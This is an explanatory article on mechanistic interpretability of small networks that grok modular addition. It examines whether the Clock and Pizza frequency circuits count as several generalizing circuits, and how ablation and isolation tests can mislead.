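# Several Generalizing Circuits in One Trained Neural Network

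## What does it mean for one network to hold several circuits that generalize?

A trained neural network sometimes contains more than one internal mechanism that gives right answers on inputs it was not trained on. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, call such a mechanism a circuit. Most of what they know about networks with several such circuits comes from very small networks that do arithmetic, where a person can write the mechanism as a formula and check it against the numbers stored in the network.

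### Networks, weights and circuits

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that starts from numbers encoding the input. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies those numbers by its own coefficients, called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training changes only the weights. The final layer produces one score, called a logit, for each possible answer. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the answer with the highest logit is the network's answer. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, so it measures how clearly the network got a question right.

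Before training, the experimenter splits the available examples into a training set and a test set. An optimizer then adjusts the weights step by step to raise the probability of the right answers on the training set. The experimenter uses the test set only afterwards, as a check. A network that does well on the test set generalizes, while one that does well only on the training set has memorized it. Many experimenters also add weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which shrinks each weight toward zero unless it is needed to fit the training examples.

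Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the word "circuit" its current sense in *Zoom In*. They used it for a set of features (directions in the space of a layer's activations, often single neurons) and the weights that connect them. In the image-recognition network they studied, for example, simple line and curve detectors feed into better curve detectors. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, narrowed the word to mechanisms that run from input to logits. Counting circuits requires the narrower sense, because only a mechanism that reaches the output can be right or wrong on its own. A generalizing circuit is one that still gives right answers on inputs outside the training set when the experimenter removes the rest of the network.

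Removing a circuit here means ablation, which disables part of a network to see what the rest can do. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares it to lesion studies in neuroscience, in which damage to a brain region gives a clue to its function. The experimenter leaves the chosen part in place but overwrites its activations with zeros, their average over many inputs, random noise, or values copied from a run on a different input. Isolation is the reverse test, which *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, describes as switching off everything except the suspected circuit and seeing whether the behaviour survives.

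### Modular addition and grokking

The standard test task is modular addition. Given two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p−1, the network has to produce the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. Hours on a clock add this way with p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, call the task "essentially the fruit fly of grokking" and use p = 67, which gives 67 × 67 = 4,489 possible questions. The network can be tested on all of them, so its accuracy on unseen inputs can be measured exactly. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 8 comes after 7.

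Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy has reached 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. They made tables of binary operations (addition, division, the composition of permutations), and for each table they trained a small transformer on some of the entries and tested it on the rest. A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models; theirs had two layers and roughly 400,000 weights, excluding those that encode the symbols. In their best-known run, they trained the network on half the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely improved until 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up.

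The experimenters used no weight decay in that run, to show how late generalization can begin. In a comparison on permutations of five objects, weight decay was the most effective aid they tried, and with it the network needed less than half as much data as with most of the other methods. When the training set contained only 25 to 30% of the permutation table, removing one more percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%.

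Researchers dispute how far this extends beyond toy tasks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) objects that grokking on other kinds of data depends on starting the network with weights much larger than usual. Even on toy tasks, grokking depends on the training settings. Pearce and colleagues found that with somewhat stronger weight decay, training and test error fall together, with no delay. For studying circuits, the delay is mainly a convenience, because it separates in time two mechanisms that would otherwise appear at once.

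### Two questions under one name

People often confuse two questions: whether a network can hold a memorizing circuit beside a generalizing one, and whether it can hold two or more circuits that all generalize. Most of the early work on grokking is about the first question, including *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023), the paper whose title most suggests the second.

Merrill and colleagues trained networks on sparse parity, where the input is a list of 40 entries, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of three of them. The positions of those three are the same in every example but are not given to the network. The network had one layer of 1,000 neurons, and they trained it on 1,000 examples. At each stage of training, they removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights, as many as they could without changing any prediction, and counted the rest.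 The count was large during memorization but fell by orders of magnitude when test accuracy jumped, and in five runs it ended at 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. The weights of those few neurons had grown rapidly around the jump, while those of most others shrank toward zero.

The two circuits in the title are a dense one that generalizes badly and a sparse one that takes over. Pruning could not have shown whether the dense remainder also held a second generalizing circuit, because it stops at the smallest sufficient set of neurons and discards any spare. Better evidence comes from running the neurons outside the sparse set by themselves. They got worse at matching the full network's test answers after the jump, which counts against a complete second generalizing circuit.

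Merrill and colleagues write that the dense circuit is "not exactly memorizing". When they trained a transformer on modular addition, test accuracy before the jump was already above chance. It matched the share of test questions that a lookup table could answer by swapping a and b and finding the swapped pair in the training set. For division, where the order matters, accuracy before the jump was near zero. A lookup table with swapping is a partial circuit, because it answers some unseen inputs correctly but needs something else for the rest. Memorizing and generalizing are therefore less distinct than the two-circuit account suggests.

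The two mechanisms also overlap in time. The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* cites a finding by Neel Nanda and colleagues that the circuits for the general algorithm begin to form near the start of training, while memorization still determines almost every output. Varma and colleagues attribute the memorizing circuit's later decline to its lower efficiency, where efficiency is the size of the logits a circuit produces for a given size of its weights.

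A commenter under the forum post guessed that a finished network has "at least one and possibly several subnetworks" that perform well, which would explain why pruning does so little damage. A network with no memorizing phase shows why it is hard to tell whether there are several generalizing circuits. *MINAR* (2026) examined such a network, trained to imitate the Bellman-Ford algorithm, a classic method for finding shortest paths. The full network did well on the test set after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the weights that make up its final circuit could not generalize by themselves until about pass 3,000. In between, the right answers depended on weights outside that circuit. The timing alone doesn't show whether those weights formed a second working circuit or supplied a missing piece of the only one.

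### Four situations that look alike

Suppose a network answers every test question correctly, and two parts of it both seem responsible. There are at least four possible explanations.

The simplest case is duplication. A network for clock arithmetic could have 40 neurons, with neurons 1 to 20 forming a complete adder and neurons 21 to 40 repeating it weight for weight. Each copy puts the right answer 5 points ahead of every wrong one, and the output layer adds the two contributions, so the full network has a margin of 10. Exact copies are a simplification, but near-copies do occur. Pearce and colleagues mention that weight decay on squared weights leaves redundant neurons on a parity task much like Merrill's.

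A network might also contain two different algorithms for the same task. Suppose the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to n. One part of the network keeps a running total, while another multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. For n = 4, the first part computes 1, 3, 6 and then 10, while the second computes 20 and halves it to get 10. Both methods give the same answer for every n, so someone who sees only the answers can't tell that there are two methods or which one the network is using.

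Some partial circuits are reliable only together. In the clock example, one part of the network computes the answer's remainder on division by 3, which leaves four possible hours. Another computes the remainder on division by 4, which leaves three. Exactly one hour satisfies both. Each part computes something true about every input, including inputs not seen in training, but neither can determine the hour alone. In a milder case, a part ranks the right answer first, but by so narrow a margin that small disturbances elsewhere in the network change the answer.

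Finally, two circuits may be two descriptions of the same mechanism. For example, ten neurons might each add 1 to the logit of the right answer, while every wrong answer gets a constant logit of 6.5. Any seven of the ten neurons are then enough for the right answer to win. One researcher could find neurons 1 to 7, another could find neurons 4 to 10, and both would report a working circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar case in language models, where an automatic search returned differently shaped circuits for different subsets of the data, and most of them worked nearly as well on one another's subsets.

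### Tests of independence, and how they come apart

A claim that a network holds several independent circuits should pass three tests: each circuit can do the task alone, the network can still do it if any one circuit is removed and the others remain, and the circuits' weights overlap little. Overlap between two circuits is usually measured as the number of parts they share divided by the number of parts that belong to at least one of them. The results for the invented examples are below.

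| Example | Each part in isolation | Network without one part | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a clock adder | always right | still right, margin falls from 10 to 5 | none |
| Running total and formula | always right | still right | little beyond input and output |
| Remainders by 3 and by 4 | right one time in four, or one in three | falls back on guessing | none |
| Neurons 1–7 and neurons 4–10 | always right | always wrong | 4 of 10 neurons |

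Copies and different algorithms pass together, and only a look at the intermediate quantities will separate them.

Researchers usually remove a circuit to show that the network needs it, whereas the removal test for several circuits checks whether performance survives. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), for instance, reports that deleting the small set of nodes in a circuit severely impaired the network on the task, and offers this as confirmation that the circuit is the real one. That inference is reasonable, but the result is also evidence against a complete spare circuit, which would have kept performance up.

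If a network consisted of only two circuits, deleting one would isolate the other, so the isolation and removal tests could not give conflicting results. With three parts, they can. Suppose each part adds 2 points to the right answer's score, and the strongest wrong answer scores 3. The network still answers correctly after losing any one part, because the other two add up to 4, but a single part scores only 2 and fails. Someone who ran only the removal test would mistake the three partial circuits for redundant ones.

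*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses logic gates to explain why sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other. When a result needs both A and B, disabling either one breaks it, and restoring only one does not repair it. When either A or B is enough, disabling one changes nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a network with two identical, disjoint paths joined by an OR. Either path reproduces the network's behaviour, so a search that prefers small circuits keeps one and drops the other. The circuit it returns is correct but wrongly appears to be the only one.

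Removing parts of a network one at a time can miss parts that are each sufficient for the same behavior. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from philosophy in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to break it. If either throw is removed, the bottle still breaks, so testing one throw at a time suggests that neither mattered. The remedy is to remove parts in combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each added neuron. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, which a computer can test exhaustively.

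Mueller also warns against expecting too many cases of this kind. In 2024 he noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model, and that when several causes in a network produce one effect, their contributions usually add up, each with a measurable share. The two clock adders behave like this. Deleting one copy halves the logit margin but leaves accuracy unchanged, so two researchers could run the same experiment and disagree about whether the copy mattered because one recorded accuracy and the other recorded logits.

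Backup circuits are a harder problem. In some language models, ablating an important attention head (a component that moves information between words) causes another head, almost inactive until then, to take over much of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the replacement compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A perfect backup could pass all three tests: it would suffice in isolation because removing everything else would activate it, the main circuit would be dispensable because the backup would replace it, and the two need not share weights. Yet on an ordinary run, only the main circuit would contribute to the output. Detecting this requires also measuring how much each circuit contributes to the logits in the unmodified network.

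The result of an ablation also depends heavily on the values the experimenter writes into the ablated part. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that mattered for two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But overwriting the same 12 with their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant that the rest of the network relied on, and there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city. Testing a circuit in isolation is especially vulnerable to this problem because it overwrites nearly everything else in the network. A good circuit can fail the test because the experimenter zeroed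 a constant it depends on, and pass once averages replace the zeros.

How much two circuits overlap depends on whether we count whole components or single neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits that language models use for different tasks. With whole components as the unit, one search method gave overlaps between 0.62 and 1.00 for every pair of tasks in the Gemma-2 models. With single neurons, average overlap never exceeded 0.12. Two circuits could also share a neuron without sharing any computation, because one neuron can respond to several different things. Olah and colleagues found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Some sharing is unavoidable. For example, two circuits for modular addition have to read the same two symbols and write to the same list of answers.

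Even when all three tests agree, they can mislead. Take the ten neurons again and lower the constant for wrong answers from 6.5 to 4.5, so that any five are enough. Neurons 1 to 5 and neurons 6 to 10 are each sufficient alone, the network survives the loss of either group, and the groups share no neurons. By all three tests, these are two independent circuits. But every other split into two groups of five also passes, such as odd-numbered and even-numbered neurons, and there are 126 such splits in total. It is more sensible to describe the ten neurons as doing one job that needs only five of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar ambiguity in real networks small enough to list every candidate circuit.

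## How does a network use several frequencies to add modulo a prime?

To work out how many mechanisms a set of neurons forms, it helps to know what each neuron computes, as well as which neurons are enough for the task. Researchers have worked this out in unusual detail for modular addition. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) gave a first account, and *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) described one trained network closely. That network turns each number into an angle on each of five circles, adds the angles on each circle, and sums the five results in the logits.

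### The Clock algorithm

The numbers 0 to p−1 can be placed around a circle, with spacing set by a whole number k, the frequency. Each step from one number to the next covers k/p of a full turn, or w = 2πk/p radians, so the numbers wind round the circle k times. The number a sits at angle wa, at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)).

When p is prime, no two numbers land on the same point. If p were 12 and k were 4, the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 would all share a point. Frequencies k and p−k go around the same circle in opposite directions, so there are (p−1)/2 different frequencies.

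The next step is to find the point at angle w(a + b). Two identities from school trigonometry give its coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

The division by p needs no extra work, because adding p to a number moves it a whole number of turns, back to the same point. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by a third identity:

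cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

For each c, the right-hand side is a weighted sum of two numbers that the network already has, so the last layer can compute it with cos(wc) and sin(wc) as weights. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. Nanda and colleagues called this procedure Fourier multiplication, but it is now better known as the Clock, a name from *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

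Take p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 2. The right answer is 1, since 3 + 5 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. One step is two sevenths of a turn, about 102.9°, so 3 is at 308.6° and 5 is at 514.3°, or 154.3°. Their coordinates are (0.62, −0.78) and (−0.90, 0.43). The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which are the coordinates of 1. The scores for all seven answers are below, for this frequency and the other two for p = 7.

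| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Each frequency puts the right answer first with a margin of 0.38, but the runners-up differ. Adding the three raises the margin to 3.5.

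The case for several frequencies is stronger when p is large. With p = 113, two wrong answers are next to the correct one on every circle, and both score 0.998. At frequency 14, these answers are off by 8. Nanda and colleagues point out that the same answers score −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two frequencies rules them out. Answers that are off by 16 score 0.994 and 0.961 at those two frequencies, but they score below zero at frequency 52. If the network's five frequencies had equal weight, the correct answer's total score would be 5, compared with about 1.4 for an answer off by 8 and 2.6 for one off by 16.

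### Five frequencies in one trained network

Nanda and colleagues analyzed a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions for p = 113, with weight decay, and it grokked after around 10,000 passes through the training set.

Nanda and colleagues looked for circles by applying a Fourier transform to the weights that encode the input symbols. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of regular waves, and a list of 113 numbers can contain waves of 56 frequencies. Only six frequencies had any appreciable size in these weights. The later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the researchers call the key frequencies.

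The other end of the network had the same structure. A grid of 113 × 512 numbers specifies how much each neuron adds to each answer's logit. Such a grid could hold up to 113 independent patterns, but this one held about ten (its rank was about 10): a cosine wave and a sine wave over the answers for each key frequency. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the grid's overall size. As the Clock requires, the neuron activity feeding each pattern closely followed cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), which accounted for 93 to 98% of its variance. A sum of five cosines, one for each key frequency, accounts for 95% of the variance in the roughly 1.44 million logits that the network produces over all possible questions.

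In 433 of the 512 neurons, one key frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity. In the other 79, no key frequency accounted for that much. Sorting the 433 neurons by frequency gives five groups, or frequency clusters. The clusters were also separate in their output weights. For example, the output weights of the 44 neurons in the cluster for frequency 14 contained almost nothing except the cosine and sine at that frequency.

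Multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb) is awkward for a network because a neuron only adds up weighted inputs and applies the ReLU. Attention heads can multiply, since a head scales what it copies from one symbol by an amount that depends on both. Two of the four heads did this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two had opposite attention patterns that cancelled out, and together they only enlarged the waves at all five frequencies. The neurons therefore did much of the multiplication, and Nanda and colleagues did not explain how.

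The random starting weights appear to determine which frequencies a network uses. Four more runs of the same experiment produced the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each. Across all five runs, only frequencies 31, 42 and 52 appeared more than once. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 networks with simplified attention for p = 59. Most had three to five key frequencies, spread about evenly over the possible values. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that the algorithm also occurs outside transformers, in a recurrent network, which takes in its inputs one after another.

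### What happens when frequencies are removed

A good match between the formula and the network's activity could be a side effect of some other computation, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the trained network and measured its loss. Loss is the quantity that training minimizes, and it is 0 when the network gives every right answer a probability of 1. Random guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, while the unaltered network had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

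| Change to the network | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons by single-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove any one other frequency from the logits | no worse |
| Remove any one key frequency from the logits | significantly higher |

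Keeping only the five key frequencies slightly improved the network, while removing them made it worse than guessing. The other four runs gave the same result, with a loss between 6.5 and 11 after the key frequencies were removed. Together, the key frequencies therefore pass the isolation test, and nothing outside them forms a spare circuit.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues conclude that all five frequencies are "necessary components" of the network. But the loss started so low that even if it rose ten-thousandfold, to 0.0024, the network would still give right answers a probability of about 99.8%. A frequency could therefore add to the margin without being needed for accuracy, as with the two copies of the clock adder.

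### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned two of these ablations into measurements they could repeat throughout training. To compute the restricted loss, they keep only a constant and the finished network's key frequencies in the logits. A low value means that the Clock circuits can already answer the questions on their own. To compute the excluded loss, they delete only the key frequencies and test on the training questions. Memorized answers should survive this, because a memorized table has no regular wave pattern and spreads over all frequencies.

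During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the excluded loss fell together with the training loss. The network was memorizing without using the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues call the next phase, which lasted until about pass 9,400, circuit formation. The ordinary training and test losses barely changed during this phase, but the excluded loss rose, which means that the network's answers to the training questions depended more and more on the key frequencies. The restricted loss began to fall. In the cleanup phase, up to about pass 14,000, the total squared size of the weights dropped sharply and the test loss suddenly fell.

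So the jump in test accuracy came after the generalizing circuits had formed, while weight decay was removing the memorized solution. In the other four runs, memorization also finished around pass 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

Both measurements require the final frequencies, which are known only after training. Nanda and colleagues mention that one could avoid this for the excluded loss by removing each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the largest resulting value.

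A bigger limitation for the question of several circuits is that both measurements treat the key frequencies together. Nanda and colleagues describe modular addition as a task "solved with a single circuit". They also tracked the size of each of the five cosines in the logits, and each one grew gradually during training. That fits equally well with five circuits forming in parallel or one circuit with five parts.

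### The Pizza algorithm

To find out what a network does when it can't use attention to multiply, Zhong and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and, in some of them, fixed the attention so that both input symbols always had the same weight. These networks could only add the two encoded numbers before they reached the neurons. They still learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, but they worked with the midpoint between the points for the two inputs.

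The position of the midpoint follows from the formulas for adding two cosines or two sines:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) / 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) / 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

Both lines contain the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). Its absolute value is the distance from the centre of the circle to the midpoint, which is 1 when a and b coincide and shrinks as they move apart. The remaining factors give a direction at half the required angle.

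On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and their sum is 4. The midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8, opposite 2, and their sum is 16, which is also 4 on a clock. All pairs that add up to 4 have their midpoints on the line from 2 to 8, and doubling the angle sends both ends of that line to 4. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, hence the name Pizza.

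Doubling an angle sounds as if it needed multiplication too, but absolute values nearly suffice, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos(2t). The two are equal at 0°, 45° and 90°, and never differ by more than about 0.17. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| is roughly its distance from the centre times cos(w(a + b)). The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the sine. Two ReLUs make an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The final step is the same as in the Clock, and the score for an answer c comes out as

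|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Pizza formula is the Clock's score multiplied by the distance from the centre to the midpoint. To check it, Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the encoding and compared the resulting logits with the predictions of both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variance, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

The extra factor is also the algorithm's weakness. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. The first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10, but both have their midpoint at the centre, so the sum can't be determined from the midpoint. When p is odd, no pairs are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. For p = 59, the factor falls as low as 0.027 on every circle, and small errors elsewhere in the network can then change the answer. With only one circle left, accuracy fell to zero at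 some values of a − b.

Different input pairs are nearly opposite on different circles, so when one frequency gives a pair a small factor, others can compensate. In the example with p = 7, the pair 3 and 5 has a factor of only 0.22 at frequency 2, which cuts the margin from 0.38 to 0.08, but its factors at frequencies 1 and 3 are 0.62 and 0.90. The pair 4 and 4 has the same sum and a factor of 1 at every frequency. Clock and Pizza networks both need several frequencies to separate the right answer from its neighbours, but only a Pizza network also needs them to handle all the input pairs.

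Zhong and colleagues found another remedy, which they call accompanying pizzas. For each main circle, the encoding also contained a circle at twice the frequency. Two numbers half a turn apart on the main circle coincide on the accompanying one, so their midpoint there is far from the centre. The midpoint's direction is already w(a + b) and doesn't need doubling. With its sign reversed, this contribution raises the right answer's score for nearly opposite pairs but lowers it for close ones, so it is useful only as a supplement. The accompanying circles made little difference in the finished network, which was still 99.7% accurate without them. In another run, removing a similar circle early in training lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

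### How ReLU neurons double an angle

The formula with two absolute values is a simplification. In one attention-free network, Zhong and colleagues found 44 hidden units working on a single circle, each with its own weights, and the sum of their outputs followed the doubled angle. Yip and colleagues explained why such a sum works.

They studied a network with constant attention and key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Within a frequency cluster, each neuron receives a wave with its own phase, meaning the amount by which the wave is shifted. Call it φ. Ignoring the distance factor, the neuron's activity is ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)). Its output weights form a wave over the answers, and the phase of that wave was almost exactly 2φ. The phases in a cluster were scattered all round the circle. Adding up the neurons then approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron as one thin rectangle,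 and that area has an exact value:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

Cutting off the negative half of a wave introduces a component at twice the frequency. The doubled phase in the output weights picks out that component, and the other components cancel when many neurons with different phases are summed.

For the four key frequencies, the sum over the actual neurons differed from the exact integral by 3 to 5%. The account fits most of the 151 networks. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. In those 100 networks, 82% of the frequency clusters had errors below 10%.

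The integral also gives a reason to count circuits by frequency rather than by an arbitrary division of the neurons. Neurons in one cluster are samples of the same curve, so a random half of a large cluster would estimate the same quantity less accurately. Splitting the cluster in two would give two coarser copies of one computation, much like splitting the ten interchangeable neurons, whereas clusters at different frequencies compute different quantities.

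Newer work supports this picture in more kinds of networks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, a ReLU network with random phases adds correctly with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds evenly spread phases in wide trained networks. Those networks still worked perfectly when the experimenters replaced the ReLU after training with various other functions, provided each function had a part that treats x and −x alike, as the absolute value does. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), training also sorted the neurons by frequency and spread their phases in a network that squares its inputs instead of using ReLUs.

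The number of frequencies a network uses depends on the set-up. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes two-layer networks trained on every possible question. Each neuron learned one frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly across all the frequencies. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a lone ReLU neuron trained without weight decay can instead learn a mixture of frequencies.

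Even in the networks of Yip and colleagues, most neurons carry more than one frequency. Their main network could not multiply through attention, yet the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its logits, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. This is one of several reasons why researchers dispute how distinct the two algorithms are. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a weaker, secondary wave in the neurons, usually at twice a neuron's main frequency. Neurons at frequency 12, for example, also carried some of frequency 24. The secondary wave contributes a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)), which raises the right answer's score for nearly opposite pairs, where the Pizza score is weakest. The accompanying pizzas supply the same correction. In this example, the neurons that do the main computation at frequency 12 also carry the correction at frequency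 24. About 84% of the neurons across the 151 networks had such a secondary wave.

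## Is each frequency a complete circuit or a part of one?

Nanda and colleagues treated the five frequencies in their network as a single circuit. Later work often counts them differently. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), for example, associates each frequency with its own circuit and describes earlier findings the same way. If one frequency can do modular addition alone, a network with five frequencies holds five generalizing circuits. Otherwise, the five are partial circuits, and the network may hold only one complete circuit, made up of all of them.

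### What one frequency can do on paper

For p = 11, there are five frequencies. If a network computes the Clock formula exactly and gives each frequency a strength of 1, a wrong answer's score depends only on its distance from the right answer, counted the shorter way around the circle of eleven numbers, so five columns cover all ten wrong answers.

| Frequencies | Right answer | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 3 | Off by 4 | Off by 5 | Margin |
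|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.415 | −0.142 | −0.655 | −0.959 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.142 | −0.959 | 0.415 | 0.841 | −0.655 | 0.159 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.699 | −0.544 | 0.273 | 0.186 | −1.614 | 1.301 |
| 1 to 5 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 5.5 |

Frequency 1 alone ranks the right answer first on all 121 questions, so it is a complete circuit if judged by accuracy. But its margin is only 0.159. When the scores are converted to probabilities, the right answer gets about 20% and each of its two neighbours about 17%. Frequencies 1 and 3 together raise the right answer to 41%, and all five frequencies raise it to 96%.

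Adding a new frequency raises the margin much more than strengthening an existing one. Doubling the strength of frequency 1 would double its margin to 0.317, whereas adding frequency 3 raises it to 1.301. This is because the wrong answers that score highest at frequency 3 are off by 4, and those score badly at frequency 1. The margin per frequency therefore rises from 0.159 with one frequency to 0.65 with two and 1.1 with five. The gain also depends on which frequencies the network combines. Frequencies 1 and 2 together have a margin of only 0.743, because an answer that is off by 1 scores well above zero on both.

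As p grows, the numbers get closer together on the circle, and the margin of a single frequency, 1 − cos(2π/p), shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/p². It is 0.0057 for p = 59 and 0.0015 for p = 113. Larger weights could make this margin any size, but weight decay penalizes them, and they would magnify errors in the computation along with the scores.

The exact Pizza formula also gets every question right with one frequency when p is odd, but its margins are even smaller. For p = 59, the smallest distance factor leaves a margin of 0.00015.

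A real network can approach the exact formula with a single frequency if it has enough neurons. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that random-phase ReLU networks add correctly for any list of nonzero frequencies, even if every neuron has the same one. But the proof is for the limit of very many neurons. Halving the random deviations from the formula takes about four times as many neurons, and a margin of a few thousandths allows only very small deviations.

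### Isolating circles in trained networks

Zhong and colleagues tested single circles in two of their trained transformers for p = 59, one that used the Pizza algorithm and one that used the Clock. They looked for the principal components of the encoded numbers, which are the directions in which the numbers varied most. Each circle took up two components. They then kept either one pair of components or the first three pairs, deleted the rest of the encoding, and left all later weights unchanged. They call this circle isolation.

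With one circle left, the Pizza network answered 32.8% of the questions correctly. Guessing would give 1.7%, so the circle carried a lot of information about the sum. With three circles, the Pizza network reached 91.4% accuracy and the Clock network reached 100%.

The most direct test of whether a Clock frequency is complete would be the accuracy of the Clock network with a single circle, which Zhong and colleagues don't give. They do show that the logits of the right answers depended on a − b in the Pizza network, as the formula predicts, but varied with a + b in the Clock network, which the formula doesn't predict. They conjecture that the Clock network adds the angles almost perfectly and that only the last step, which turns an angle into logits, becomes inaccurate after isolation.

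The formulas explain part of the difference between the two networks. The Pizza network's main circles had frequencies 3, 15 and 17. At equal strength, the Clock formula would give these three a margin of at least 1.06 on every question, nearly 190 times the margin of one frequency. The Pizza formula gives the same 1.06 when a and b are equal, but when they are 26 apart, the three distance factors are 0.53, 0.34 and 0.03, and the margin drops to 0.07. So even with three circles, a small error can change a Pizza network's answer to some questions.

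### The accompanying circles

The paper contains several other accuracy figures for the same Pizza network. They differ because each test left different parts of the network in place.

| What remained of the encoding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One main circle | 32.8% |
| The first six principal components (three main circles) | 91.4% |
| Everything except the three accompanying circles | 99.7% |
| The three accompanying circles | 16.7% |
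| All six circles | 100% |

A footnote gives 99.7% for the three main circles, which seems to contradict the 91.4%. An appendix reports 99.7% as the result of removing the accompanying circles from the trained network. That would leave weak traces of other frequencies in the encoding, whereas keeping only six components deletes them. The traces probably explain the difference, about 290 of the 3,481 possible questions, although Zhong and colleagues don't say so. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* that principal components match the circles only loosely, so another possible cause is that keeping only six components slightly damaged the main circles.

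The figure of 16.7% has a clearer explanation. An accompanying circle, which has twice the frequency of its main circle, gives an answer c the following score, where w is the main circle's step size:

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

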